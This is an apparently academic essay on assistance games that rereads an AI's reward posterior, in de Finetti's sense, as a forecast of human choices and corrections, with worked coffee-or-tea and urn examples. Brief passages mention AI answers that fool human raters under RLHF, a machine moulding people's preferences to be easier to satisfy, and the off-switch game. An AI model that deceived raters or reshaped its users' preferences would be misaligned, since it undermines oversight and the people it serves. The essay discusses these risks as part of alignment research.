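# Reading an AI's Uncertainty About Human Rewards as a Forecast of Human Responses

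## Assistance games and the view that the reward is a hidden fact

An assistance game is a mathematical model of a human and an AI system working together towards the human's goal. They share a reward function, a rule that scores whatever happens, but only the human knows it. The AI system has to learn it by watching the human and be useful in the meantime.

Stuart Russell and other researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, developed assistance games to replace the usual way of building AI systems, in which a designer writes down an objective and the system optimises it. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued that this approach becomes dangerous as systems get more capable, because people can rarely state what they want completely and correctly, and a capable system will keep pursuing a wrong objective even when they object. He proposed three principles instead: the machine's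 only objective is to realise human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) uses the same three principles to define alignment in an assistance game.

An agent of this kind (an "agent" is anything that perceives and acts) keeps its uncertainty as a probability distribution over the rewards the human might have. The founding papers describe this distribution as if it were about a real feature of the human that existed before the agent started watching. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti held that the parameters in a statistical model are only tools for predicting things one can observe. On that view, the distribution over rewards is only a forecast of what the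 human will choose, rate, veto or correct. It isn't obvious whether an agent could work on that basis, or whether it would become a different sort of agent with different incentives.

### The game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the definition of an assistance game that later work builds on. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function that would explain a record of behaviour. They saw two problems with using it to teach robots what people want. First, a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted the inferred reward as its own would try to get coffee for itself. Second, the method assumes that people behave as if nobody were watching, but a person who knows that a robot is learning will explain things, demonstrate them slowly and point out what can go wrong. They therefore modelled the interaction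 as a game in which the human is also a player and the robot's one permanent objective is to maximise the human's reward.

A game of this kind has the following parts:

- a set of world states, s;
- a set of actions for the human, a^H, and another for the agent, a^R;
- a transition rule, which gives the probability of the next state from the current state and both actions;
- a set Θ of possible reward parameters. Each parameter θ picks out one reward function R(s, a^H, a^R; θ);
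- a prior distribution P₀ over the starting state and θ;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The game begins with a random draw of the starting state and θ from P₀. Only the human sees θ, though both players know P₀. At each step, both players act, see each other's actions, and receive the same reward. The agent's policy may depend on all the states and actions so far, but not on θ itself. The best pair of policies is the one with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards.

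θ can encode almost anything a person might be after. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built an assistant for the video game Minecraft in which θ is the complete block-by-block plan of a house, and they suggest that for a coding assistant it might be the set of tests a program has to pass. Real situations are messier than the definition. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, interviewed on the podcast AXRP in 2021, called it the simplest base case of an assistance game, and said that the situation people actually face has many humans in it, rewards that shift over time and a great deal of missing information.

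Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the game always has an optimal pair of policies in which behaviour depends only on the current state of the world and the agent's distribution over θ. The agent can discard the rest of its history, because that distribution contains everything it has learned about the human that it needs to act well. This matters here because any interpretation of the distribution is also an interpretation of all that learning.

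### From choices to a distribution over rewards

The agent cannot learn anything from behaviour without some assumption about how rewards show up in behaviour. This assumption is the choice model. The usual one makes better actions more likely without making them certain:

P(a | s, θ) = exp(β Q(s, a; θ)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′; θ))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ open to the human. Q(s, a; θ) is the value of action a, the total reward the human can expect after taking it if θ is the true parameter. In a one-step problem, this is just the reward. The number β sets how reliably the human picks high-value actions. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses the same model and gives its two limits. As β approaches 0, the human chooses at random, and as β grows without limit, the human takes only the best actions, choosing with equal probability among any that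 tie.

In a simulated navigation task, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how close to optimal the robot's inference assumed the human to be. The robot did best with an intermediate value. A robot that assumes the human acts randomly learns nothing from the human's actions. If it assumes the human is perfectly rational, many reward functions predict exactly the same path, so the human cannot show it which one is correct.

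Given a choice model, Bayes' rule does the learning. After the human takes action a, the agent multiplies the prior probability of each θ by the probability that θ gave to that action, then rescales so that the total is 1:

P(θ | a) ∝ P(a | θ) P(θ)

The result is the reward posterior. The agent can do two things with it. It can forecast the human's next choice, by averaging the choice model's predictions over θ:

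P(a′ | a) = Σ P(a′ | θ) P(θ | a)

This is the predictive distribution, and θ no longer appears in it because the sum has averaged it out. (The formula assumes that successive choices are independent once θ is given.) The agent can also decide what to do, by picking the action with the highest expected reward:

choose a^R to maximise Σ R(a^R; θ) P(θ | a)

An agent that acts by this rule is a latent-reward agent.

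### Coffee or tea

Suppose a human prefers either coffee or tea. The preferred drink has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. The agent initially assigns probability 1/2 to each preference and uses β = 1.

Under the choice model, the human then picks the preferred drink with probability e / (e + 1), or about 0.731, and the other drink with probability about 0.269, so this human is fairly erratic.

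The human picks coffee. Each preference had a prior probability of 0.5. A coffee-lover would make this choice with probability 0.731 and a tea-lover with probability 0.269, so the posterior probability that the human prefers coffee is 0.5 × 0.731 / (0.5 × 0.731 + 0.5 × 0.269) = 0.731.

The human will pick coffee next time with probability 0.607. They prefer coffee with probability 0.731, and if so, they will pick it with probability 0.731, which contributes 0.534 to the total. They prefer tea with probability 0.269, and if so, they will pick coffee with probability 0.269, which contributes 0.072. The total was calculated before rounding these two parts.

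And what should the agent serve? Coffee has an expected reward of 0.731 and tea of 0.269. Coffee is ahead by 0.462.

Here is how the numbers move if the human goes on picking coffee:

| Coffee choices so far | Probability that the human prefers coffee | Forecast that the next choice is coffee | Expected advantage of serving coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.607 | 0.462 |
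| 2 | 0.881 | 0.676 | 0.762 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 0.709 | 0.905 |

The forecast and the decision both come from the same posterior, and the calculation doesn't require anyone to say which of the two it is for. The decision depends on the probability that the person prefers coffee, which approaches 1 as they keep choosing it. But the forecast probability that they will choose coffee next can never rise above 0.731, because the agent assumes that even someone who prefers coffee picks tea by mistake at a fixed rate. After seeing the person choose coffee a hundred times, the agent always serves coffee but still puts the chance that they choose tea next at more than a quarter.

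An agent can replace its distribution over rewards with the average reward once learning is over. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved this for games that split into a learning phase and a later phase in which the robot acts alone. In the later phase, the robot should act as though θ equalled its posterior mean. The average is not enough while there is more to find out. *If We Succeed* (Russell, 2022) says the main difference between an assistance game and the older kind of AI is that preference information keeps flowing to the machine while it runs. In the coffee example, an agent that serves coffee after one observation has an expected reward of 0.731. Asking the human and getting a fully reliable answer would raise this to 1, so asking is worthwhile if it reduces the reward by less than 0.269. An agent with only the average reward has no reason to ask, because its objective leaves nothing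 to learn.

### When the human chooses with the agent in mind

The coffee drinker was just having a drink, but a human who knows the agent is learning may choose differently, and then the same choice is evidence for something else.

In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human makes two paperclips, two staples, or one of each. A robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. If θ = 0.49, staples are slightly better, and a human working alone would make two, worth 1.02 in all. But if the robot responds to two staples with 90 more, those are worth 45.9, whereas 50 of each would be worth 50. By making one of each, the human gives up 0.02 now and gains 4.1 from the robot's better-informed response. In the equilibrium of this game, the human makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly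 0.446 to 0.554), whereas a human working alone would do so only at exactly 0.5.

A robot can fail to learn the human's goal if it ignores that the human may choose moves partly for their effect on the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe a human and a robot building one of two block shapes. At a certain point, placing a block at the side is the only best move for the first shape, while for the second, placing it at the side or on top is equally good. Suppose the human wants the first shape and places a block at the side. A robot that assumes a perfectly rational human working alone will only double its odds on the first shape, because a human building the second would make the same move half the time. If the robot began with a probability below one third on the first shape, it ends below one half and builds the wrong one, however rational the human is. A robot that accounts for the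 human's influence on it avoids this limit, and in the class of games Lazarski and Fernández Fisac study, it identifies the goal in a single step.

The posterior depends on the agent's assumptions about human behavior as well as on the evidence. Two agents can watch a person put the same block in the same place and reach different distributions over θ because they started with different assumptions about why people act as they do.

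### The case for a hidden fact

On the hidden-fact reading, the reward posterior is about a real feature of the human that was fixed before the agent acted. This is the natural way to read the definition, and the people who developed assistance games mostly talk this way. Russell writes in *If We Succeed* that our objectives "are in us, and not in the machines", and treats choices, commands, requests and even inaction as evidence about them. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, describes systems that respond to uncertainty about a person's "true, unobserved, intended goal", which the person's actions reveal.

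In *Human Compatible*, Russell explains preferences by asking the reader to imagine watching two films, each showing in full detail a future life they might lead. Their preference is for the life they would then say they want. Russell adds that a preference with no effect on any actual or hypothetical choice would probably be meaningless. So the hidden fact is tied to behaviour, though through choices that nobody will ever face.

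The most practical reason to suppose that such a fact exists is that a reward carries over to situations nobody has observed. Russell gives the example of Pieter Abbeel's work on model helicopters, which expert pilots can fly through loops and spirals. Replaying a pilot's control movements works badly because conditions are never quite the same twice, and the same movements can end in a crash. Abbeel's algorithm instead learned what the pilot was trying to achieve, in the form of constraints on the flight path, and found its own way to achieve it in the current conditions. Russell reports that the results were better than the pilots' own. Similarly, an agent can't tell directly from a long record of coffee and tea choices what to bring someone in a café that has neither, but it has some basis for choosing if its hypotheses are about warmth or caffeine.

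Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this kind of transfer in simulation. A robot first watched a simulated human move around a grid, then had to act alone from a random starting point. When the human went straight to the best spot and stayed there, the robot learned where that spot was and little else. When the human toured several good areas in order to teach, the robot inferred a reward function much closer to the true one. Across 500 randomly drawn reward parameters, the teaching demonstrations led to better results on every measure. The test was small and artificial, and the simulated human had a θ because the experimenters gave it one. Still, it shows that an inferred reward can guide behaviour in places the demonstration never reached, and that how well it does so depends on how good the inference was.

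Treating the reward as hidden also lets the agent separate what people want from the mistakes they make. Russell's example in *If We Succeed* is a chess player who lost after making a move that led to a forced defeat. A machine that assumed perfect rationality would conclude that the player wanted to lose. To avoid this, the machine needs to model both the player's limits and the goal those limits kept the player from achieving. Similarly, the agent serving the coffee drinker predicts a fair number of tea choices but doesn't count them as reasons to serve tea.

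The distinction also applies to means and ends. In *Human Compatible*, Russell describes an official who takes bribes because their salary is too low to pay for their children's education. A machine that copied the official would learn to take bribes, whereas one that inferred the official's preferences would learn that the children's education matters a great deal and would look for a way to pay for it that did not harm anyone. Russell described a related problem in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours. Someone at a cash machine appears to be withdrawing money, but they could be making the same movements to steal it or to act in a film. If they step back and repeat the movements, and a person with a camera comes into view, the film becomes the better explanation. People constantly make such inferences without noticing, and it is hard to describe them except as inferences about purposes.

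Inferring a person's reward from their behavior depends on a roughly correct model of how people choose. An agent that overrates the chess player's skill will misinterpret the player's moves, and Russell says that machines will have to take account of how human thinking actually works. But a defender of the hidden-fact reading can fairly reply that inferring anything unseen requires a model of this kind. Doctors, for example, need a theory of how diseases produce symptoms to infer a disease from its symptoms.

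Perhaps the most important safety advantage of assistance games is that neither player can change the reward function, because θ is fixed in the initial draw. An agent that hides the tea will see the human choose coffee more often, but if the human prefers tea, serving coffee still earns no reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common method of training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, an answer that fools the rater scores as well as one that helps. Laidlaw and colleagues say that assistance games remove the incentive to deceive because performance "depends on the true latent reward function, rather than human feedback". The same idea underlies the off-switch game, a small assistance game about whether a robot will let a human turn it off, in which the human's decision gives the robot evidence about a reward function that the robot cannot change.

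The argument does not need θ to be constant. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) lets the human have a different preference in every round, but requires the whole sequence to be fixed before play begins, so that no preference is a response to what the assistant did. The paper also proves that learning to assist well faces fundamental limits without this restriction. Real preferences may not satisfy it. Russell, a co-author of the paper, had already written in *If We Succeed* that preferences seem to change with experience, and that a machine might gradually mould them into ones that are easier to satisfy. The reward's independence from the agent is therefore an assumption of the model rather than a finding about people.

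The hidden-fact reading makes good sense of how these agents work, but it requires θ to refer to something. Suppose that values are not facts, and that "prefers coffee" only describes the choices a person makes and would make. Every number in the coffee example stays the same, but it is no longer clear what the 0.731 is a probability of. When a forecaster gives a 73% chance of rain tomorrow, we can find out tomorrow whether it rains. Nothing ever settles whether θ was "coffee" in that way, because the agent never observes θ, only more choices. The posterior is either about a fact that no observation will ever show directly or about something else. The obvious candidates are the things the agent will go on to observe, such as the next cup the human picks, the next complaint, or the next correction.

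## De Finetti's view that parameters are tools for prediction

Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985) took the second option for statistics as a whole. A parameter in a statistical model is typically a number that nobody observes, such as a coin's chance of landing heads. De Finetti thought that such a number can be useful in forecasting even if nothing real corresponds to it. He set out this view in a 1937 paper, *Foresight: Its Logical Laws, Its Subjective Sources*, and again in *Theory of Probability* (1970).

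### Bets that someone can settle

For de Finetti, a probability is how strongly a person expects an event, given what that person knows. Poirier (2010), in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*, explains de Finetti's famous remark "Probability does not exist" to mean that probability reflects someone's beliefs about reality and is not a property of reality itself. Two people can therefore give the same event different probabilities without either getting a fact wrong.

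Each person's probabilities still have to be consistent with one another. *The subjective theory* (Gillies, 2000) describes a test that de Finetti and the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey arrived at independently. Someone names a price, as a fraction of the stake, for a bet on an event. An opponent then sets the size of the stake and chooses who takes which side. Because the opponent chooses sides after the price is named, the first person has no reason to name a price other than the one they believe in. Their prices are coherent if the opponent can't find a set of bets that wins whatever happens. Someone who would pay 60p for a £1 bet on rain and 60p for a £1 bet on no rain is incoherent, since the two bets cost £1.20 and always return £1. Ramsey and de Finetti showed that prices are coherent exactly when they obey the ordinary axioms of probability.

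A bet can be settled only if someone can find out who won. A bet on the next toss of a coin is settled when the coin lands, but a bet that the coin's true chance of heads lies between 0.4 and 0.6 can never be settled, because any finite run of tosses is possible whatever the chance is (unless it is exactly 0 or 1). De Finetti therefore gave probabilities only to events that someone could verify. Berkovitz, in *On de Finetti's instrumentalist philosophy of probability*, argues that this restriction is fundamental to the theory and that nearly all its interpreters have overlooked it. In *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, Fortini and Petrone (2024) describe parameters as an intermediate step, given probabilities only to help predict observable events.

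Berkovitz points out that de Finetti treated bets as a way to measure opinions people already have, not as the definition of probability. He also worried that bets could measure those opinions inaccurately, for instance because a bettor facing a bookmaker may have reasons to hide what they think. He came to prefer scoring rules. Under the quadratic rule, a forecaster who announces probability r receives a penalty of (1 − r)² if the event happens and r² if it doesn't. Forecasters minimize their expected penalty by announcing the probability they actually believe. Someone who expects the event with probability 0.75 has an expected penalty of 0.1875 if they announce 0.75, and 0.21 if they exaggerate to 0.9.

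Critics have often complained that coherence is a very weak requirement, since a coherent person can still be nearly certain that the sun won't rise. Berkovitz replies that de Finetti also expected people to reach their probabilities by careful inductive reasoning from all the information they had, and that the critics have confused his claim that probabilities are subjective with the claim that any probability is acceptable. I think Berkovitz is right about de Finetti, though his reply leaves open what careful reasoning consists of.

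### Exchangeability

De Finetti's main contribution to that question was the idea of exchangeability. A person judges a series of observations exchangeable if they would give the same probability to the same results in any order. For three yes/no trials, with 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, this means, for example, giving equal probability to 011, 101 and 110. An infinite series is exchangeable if the same holds for every finite part of it.

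Poirier calculates that someone needs 2^N − 1 numbers to specify their opinions about N yes/no trials, but only N if they judge the trials exchangeable. For ten trials, this reduces the count from 1,023 to ten.

Exchangeability is a weaker assumption than independence, and it allows a person to learn from earlier trials. If they treat trials as independent with a fixed probability of success, a hundred successes in a row don't change their forecast for the next trial. Exchangeable trials can be dependent, so earlier results can change the forecast. The trials depend on each other in the person's opinions, because each result is informative about the others. Fortini and Petrone stress that this dependence isn't a physical link between trials.

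They give the example of drawing balls, with replacement, from an urn that holds an unknown mixture of two colours. Someone who thinks the order of the draws carries no information assigns the draws the same probabilities as if a lottery had first chosen the mixture. But the urn has had the same contents all along, and the imagined lottery only describes how the person uses information.

### The representation theorem

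De Finetti proved that anyone who judges an infinite series of yes/no trials exchangeable must have probabilities of a particular form. For any n trials in a given order, of which s are successes,

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫ q^s (1 − q)^(n − s) π(dq)

where the integral runs over q from 0 to 1. Inside it is the probability of those results if every trial succeeded independently with chance q. The integral averages this over q, with weights given by the distribution π. So the person's opinions are a mixture of opinions about coins with different biases, even if they have never thought about coins or biases.

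The proof shows where q comes from. The version in McGill University's *The de Finetti Representation Theorem* begins with a long but finite series of N trials. Suppose the person knew that exactly T would be successes. Every arrangement of those successes would then be equally probable by exchangeability, so the first n trials would be like n balls drawn without replacement from an urn of N balls, T of them marked "success". The person doesn't know T, so they average over its possible values.

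As N grows, whether you put the balls back matters less and less. If 80% of the balls are marked, the probability that two draws without replacement both succeed is 0.622 with 10 balls, 0.638 with 100 and 0.640 with 1,000. Two independent trials with chance 0.8 would give 0.64. In the limit, the fraction T/N becomes q and the person's distribution over that fraction becomes π.

The prior π is therefore a distribution over the long-run share of successes in the series. The theorem assumes only a symmetry in someone's opinions about results they might see. It does not assume that a true q exists, and Poirier emphasises that the existence of the prior is a conclusion of the theorem. Someone with these opinions must be certain that the frequency will converge, but that convergence is in their beliefs, "not necessarily in the physical universe". Poirier calls parameters "intermediate fictions".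 Fortini and Petrone are more cautious about calling them fictions, since a parameter can have a useful interpretation without being observable. But they too warn that the usual shorthand, in which the observations are independent draws from a distribution F, can misleadingly suggest that there is a true F.

### Eight successes in ten trials

Suppose someone judges a series exchangeable and has no idea how often the trials will succeed. Thomas Bayes expressed this ignorance by treating every total number of successes as equally probable. Ten trials have eleven possible totals, from 0 to 10, so each gets probability 1/11. Doing this for series of every length is equivalent to having a uniform prior over q.

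The person then sees 8 successes in 10 trials. The usual calculation goes through the parameter. The uniform prior turns into a posterior proportional to q⁸(1 − q)², and the probability that the next trial succeeds is the posterior's mean:

∫ q⁹(1 − q)² dq / ∫ q⁸(1 − q)² dq = 9/12 = 0.75

The general formula is (s + 1)/(n + 2). The forecast is a little below the observed 80% because the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra success and one extra failure.

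One can get the same answer without mentioning q. Ten trials can include exactly eight successes in 45 orders, which equally share a probability of 1/11, so the order that occurred had probability 1/495. Eleven trials can include exactly nine successes in 55 orders, which equally share a probability of 1/12, so the same record followed by another success had probability 1/660. Dividing the second probability by the first gives 495/660, or 0.75.

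An urn scheme named after George Pólya produces these forecasts mechanically. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour. After eight red draws and two black ones, the urn holds nine red balls and three black, so the chance that the next draw is red is 9/12. The urn never had a fixed proportion of red balls to discover, yet an observer who saw only the colours could not distinguish its output from that of a coin whose bias was drawn from a uniform distribution.

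The spread of the posterior over q records how unsure the person is, but the person's forecasts about several trials also reflect this uncertainty. Someone who is certain that a coin has a 75% bias and someone who has just seen 8 successes in 10 trials both forecast 0.75 for the next trial. But the first person gives ten successes in a row a probability of 0.75¹⁰, about 0.056, while the second gives it 0.124, because each further success would raise their forecast for the next trial. A proof from McGill University shows that, in general, the posterior over q is the limit of the person's forecasts for the share of successes in the next m trials, as m grows.

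Exchangeability doesn't fix π. Someone who started with the equivalent of ten successes and ten failures would forecast 18/30, or 0.6, after the same ten trials. On de Finetti's view, neither person has made an error about q. They can also expect their forecasts to converge if they keep watching the same series. After 800 successes in 1,000 trials, their forecasts would be 0.799 and 0.794.

### From forecasts back to the posterior

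A prior and a model of the trials lead to forecasts, but one could also start with the forecasts. A person states the probability of success on the first trial, and on every later trial given each possible record so far. Multiplying the forecast probabilities of the results in any series gives the probability of that series, so a complete forecasting rule determines all the person's opinions about the observations.

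Fortini and Petrone cite a theorem that a forecasting rule amounts to a judgement of exchangeability if and only if it meets two conditions. First, the forecast must depend only on which results have occurred, not on their order. Second, the probability of seeing one result and then another must equal the probability of seeing them in the reverse order. The rule (s + 1)/(n + 2) meets both conditions. After 8 successes in 10 trials, for example, the probability of a success followed by a failure is 9/12 × 3/13, which equals the probability of a failure followed by a success, 3/12 × 9/13. A rule that gives recent results more weight fails the first condition. If a rule meets both conditions, de Finetti's theorem applies and the rule's forecasts follow from some prior, whether or not the forecaster had one in mind.

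In 1949 Joseph Doob proved a theorem that makes it possible to recover the posterior from the forecasts. Fong, Holmes and Walker (2021), in *Martingale posterior distributions*, explain it by comparing two ways of drawing a parameter value at random. One is to draw it from the prior. The other is to draw a first observation from the forecast, a second from the forecast updated on the first, and so on forever, and then calculate the parameter from the complete record. Doob's theorem implies that the two values have the same distribution. The same is true after some data have come in, with the posterior in place of the prior.

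The proof relies on the posterior mean being a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value is always its current value. In the running example the mean is 0.75. A success would raise it to 10/13 and a failure would lower it to 9/13, so its expected next value is 0.75 × 10/13 + 0.25 × 9/13, which is 0.75 again. Under the conditions of the theorem, such a quantity approaches a limit as observations accumulate. The limit differs from one imagined future to another, and the posterior describes how those limits are distributed.

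Fong and colleagues conclude that statistical uncertainty comes from missing observations. Anyone who had the complete record would know the parameter exactly, so being unsure about the parameter is the same as being unsure about the rest of the record. They turned this into a procedure called predictive resampling. With 8 successes in 10 trials it goes as follows:

1. Keep the ten real results fixed.
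2. Draw an imaginary eleventh result, which is a success with probability 0.75.
3. Add it to the record and update the forecast, to 10/13 after a success or 9/13 after a failure.
4. Draw the twelfth result from the new forecast, and carry on until further draws barely change the forecast.
5. Write down the share of successes in the completed record.
6. Go back to the ten real results and repeat the whole process many times.

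With long enough runs and enough repetitions, the shares written down at step 5 follow the ordinary posterior. They average 0.75, and about 97% of them are above one half. The imaginary results fill in the missing part of the record, with each possible completion appearing in proportion to how probable the person thinks it is. They are not evidence, so generating more of them doesn't make the person any surer about q.

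Fong and colleagues tested the method on a problem with a known answer. They generated ten observations from a normal distribution with a mean of 2, and the standard Bayesian calculation gave a posterior centred on 1.84. They then simulated 1,000 further observations in each run. The final estimates from these runs had almost exactly the same distribution as the posterior.

The procedure never uses the prior directly, so the forecaster can replace the standard Bayesian forecasts with others. Fong and colleagues call the result a martingale posterior. The forecaster chooses a forecasting rule and a quantity of interest, which can be a median or anything else that the complete record would determine. The rule doesn't have to be exchangeable, but the quantity has to converge as the imaginary record grows, and a martingale condition like Doob's is enough to ensure this. Fong and colleagues see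 a practical advantage in this approach because experts don't have to give probabilities for parameters that may have no real-world meaning.

Even the question of which model is right can be treated in this way. In *A general framework for probabilistic model uncertainty*, Shirvaikar, Walker and Holmes (2024) pick the candidate model that does best on the current record, simulate one observation from it, add that observation to the record and choose again. They repeat this process over many runs, and a model's probability is the share of runs that end with it. In one illustration, they had 100 observations and two hypotheses about the mean, and they added about 2,500 simulated observations in each of 1,000 runs. The criterion for choosing between models must be able to find the correct model given unlimited data, which rules out some popular criteria. Drawing the simulated observations from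 the usual Bayesian forecast instead gives the usual Bayesian probabilities.

These results leave open whether parameters are real. Fong and colleagues write of an "unknown true sampling distribution", and a realist can consistently use predictive resampling. The results do show that someone who starts from forecasts can express everything the posterior expresses about a parameter, provided that unlimited data would reveal it. Doob's theorem requires the parameter to be identifiable, meaning that different values lead to different distributions of observations. Suppose a machine runs only if two parts both work, and the record shows only whether it ran. A complete record would fix the product of the two parts' reliabilities but leave each of them open. A posterior over the separate reliabilities would then include something that no forecast of the machine's running could recover. De Finetti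 would say that there is nothing to recover until someone proposes to test the parts.

### Finite series and series where order matters

Real series are finite, and the representation theorem can fail for finite series. Persi Diaconis discussed the simplest case in 1977. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball, and someone draws both without replacement. The possible results are red then black and black then red, each with probability 1/2, so the draws are exchangeable. But no mixture of coins gives these probabilities. Any coin has at least a 50% chance of landing the same way twice in two tosses, and so does any mixture of coins, but the two balls drawn never match.

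In 1980 Diaconis and David Freedman showed that the failure is usually small. If the n trials are part of a longer exchangeable series of N, some mixture of coins is approximately right, with an error of at most a fixed multiple of n/N. A stronger reply is that the finite case suits de Finetti's view better than the infinite one does. The finite version of the formula, which is a step in the proof of the infinite version, is exact. Its unknown quantity is T, the number of successes in the whole series, which anyone can count once the series is over.

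De Finetti's own view has a problem in the infinite case, because a limiting frequency is no more observable than a true chance. Nobody reaches the end of an infinite series. If the reason for doubting parameters is that bets about them never pay out, the same objection applies to the limit. The best answer is that the limit is a convenient stand-in for a large finite number of trials. A forecast of the share of successes in the next million trials could be checked, and it is practically the same as the posterior over q. De Finetti took a similar attitude to exact numerical probabilities. Gillies quotes him calling their precision a fiction that does no harm so long as people remember that the conclusions are approximate.

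A more common difficulty is that the order of a series often matters. Suppose a series consists of fifty successes followed by fifty failures. Under exchangeability and a uniform prior, the forecast for the next trial is 51/102, or 0.5, the same as if successes and failures had alternated. Almost anyone would expect another failure, but a person with exchangeable opinions can't come to expect one by updating on the evidence, because exchangeability rules out learning from order.

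De Finetti's answer was to weaken the judgement. Under partial exchangeability, a person treats some rearrangements as making no difference but not all of them. There are two common kinds:

- **Separate groups.** A doctor may think the order of patients irrelevant among the young and among the old, without thinking that a young patient is interchangeable with an old one. The representation then has two success rates, with a joint prior over them, and results in one group can still affect forecasts for the other.
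- **Dependence on the last result.** A person may give two series the same probability whenever they start with the same result and have the same number of each type of step, such as success to failure. They would have to treat 0010 and 0100 alike, but not 1000. Given that the series keeps returning to its starting point, the representation is a mixture of Markov chains, processes in which the chance of each result depends only on the one before.

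Fortini and Petrone review similar theorems for regression, arrays and networks.

Nobody has to commit to one of these symmetries in advance. Suppose someone is almost sure that a series is exchangeable, but gives one chance in a billion to its being a Markov chain, with uniform priors over the transition probabilities. After fifty successes and then fifty failures, they will be practically certain that it is a Markov chain, and their forecast of a success on the next trial will be about 0.02. They must have given the Markov chain some probability beforehand, but a statistician who believes in true parameters must do the same, because updating can't raise the probability of a hypothesis from zero.

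### Whether exchangeability presupposes a stable cause

The objection realists care about most is that de Finetti's account reverses the order of explanation. People presumably think the order of a die's rolls is uninformative because they think the die keeps the same shape and weight and that no roll affects the next. On this account, exchangeable opinions are reasonable only because people already believe in a stable cause. De Finetti's theorem would then recover a parameter that had been there all along.

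Gillies gives two examples of probabilities that seem objective. The first is the probability of rolling a five with a die that careful tests have shown to be perfectly balanced, and whose faces have come up about equally often in a series of trials. It seems to be a fact that this probability is 1/6. The second is the probability that an atom of a particular uranium isotope will decay within a year, which follows from quantities in physics textbooks and seems as objective as the isotope's mass. Ramsey was willing to accept two concepts of probability, one for degrees of belief and one for cases like these. De Finetti held that there is only one, and that exchangeability explains why people who start with different opinions come to agree about the die and the uranium.

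De Finetti can accept much of what the realist says about causes. He had no objection to using the die's weight and shape, which are observable, but he denied that the die has a further property, its chance of landing on five. Someone can also judge a series exchangeable without any idea of what produces it. Poirier quotes Andrew Gelman and colleagues' remark that "in practice, ignorance implies exchangeability", since a person who knows nothing that distinguishes one trial from another has no basis for treating them differently.

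But the ignorance this last reply appeals to explains only why someone would begin with exchangeable opinions, not why they should rely on them once a great deal depends on them. A person who knew nothing about a series would be wise to keep some probability on drift, cycles and sudden breaks. To be confident that order will continue not to matter over thousands of trials, they would need positive reasons, which in practice are nearly always reasons to think that the conditions are stable. So the realist seems to me to be right about where the judgement of exchangeability usually comes from. It doesn't follow that the forecasts need a true chance as well as stable conditions, and no sequence of rolls could show that they do.

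Beliefs about causes also help when conditions change. If someone glues a lead weight to one face of the die, a record of earlier rolls and a judgement that those rolls are exchangeable imply nothing about the altered die. But a physicist who understands how weight affects rolling can make a forecast before the first new roll. De Finetti's approach can accommodate this by including observations of dice with other weights and treating them all as partially exchangeable in a suitable way. The physicist's theory then becomes a compact description of how results for one die should affect forecasts for another. This position is coherent, but in practice people find those connections by thinking about causes, and would find it very hard to specify them by looking at forecasts alone.

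## Rereading the reward posterior as a forecast of choices and corrections

De Finetti's treatment of q applies to θ with little change. On the forecast reading, the reward posterior consists only of the probabilities it implies for what the human will do, such as which cup they will pick up, which draft they will send back, or whether they will switch the agent off. The agent can still calculate with θ, as a statistician calculates with a coin's bias, without assuming that θ refers to anything in the human.

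### Translating the coffee and tea posterior

The human in the earlier example prefers either coffee or tea, and picks the preferred drink with probability 0.731. After one coffee choice, the agent's probability that this human prefers coffee is also 0.731. (The numbers match because the agent started with even odds.)

"This human prefers coffee" can be read as "coffee will make up 73.1% of this human's choices in the long run", and "this human prefers tea" as "coffee will make up 26.9% of them". The agent gives the higher share probability 0.731 and the lower share probability 0.269. De Finetti's theorem justifies replacing preferences with long-run shares, and here the mixture contains only two shares. The probability that the next cup is coffee is still 0.607.

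A bet on the long run can never be settled, but a bet on the next 1,000 choices can be settled by counting them. If the higher share is right, coffee will be chosen about 731 times, give or take about 14, and if the lower share is right, about 269 times. So the agent's probability that coffee wins a majority of the next 1,000 choices is almost exactly 0.731.

As with the coin, the posterior contains more than the forecast for one cup. The agent in the example gives ten coffees in a row a probability of 0.032, while an agent certain that the long-run share of coffee was 60.7% would give them about 0.007.

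One can also work back from shares to rewards. The choice model makes the logarithm of the odds equal to β times the difference in reward, and log(0.731/0.269) is 1, the difference the example assumed. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) restate a more general result in *When Your AI Deceives You*. If people compare whole sequences of events and choose by this model, with β known, the probabilities of all their pairwise choices determine the total reward of every sequence, up to a shared constant that doesn't affect which policy is best. Without a choice model, as *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) argues, the same behaviour is compatible with any reward function, so the forecasts alone don't determine what to serve.

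### Why someone might prefer this reading

The forecast reading does not require values to be facts. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that assistance games represent uncertainty about which utility function a person has, when the person may not have one. If some values are incommensurable, as Isaiah Berlin held, there may be no true utility function to estimate. The posterior would then describe nothing on the hidden-fact reading, but on the forecast reading the 0.731 would still be a forecast about cups of coffee.

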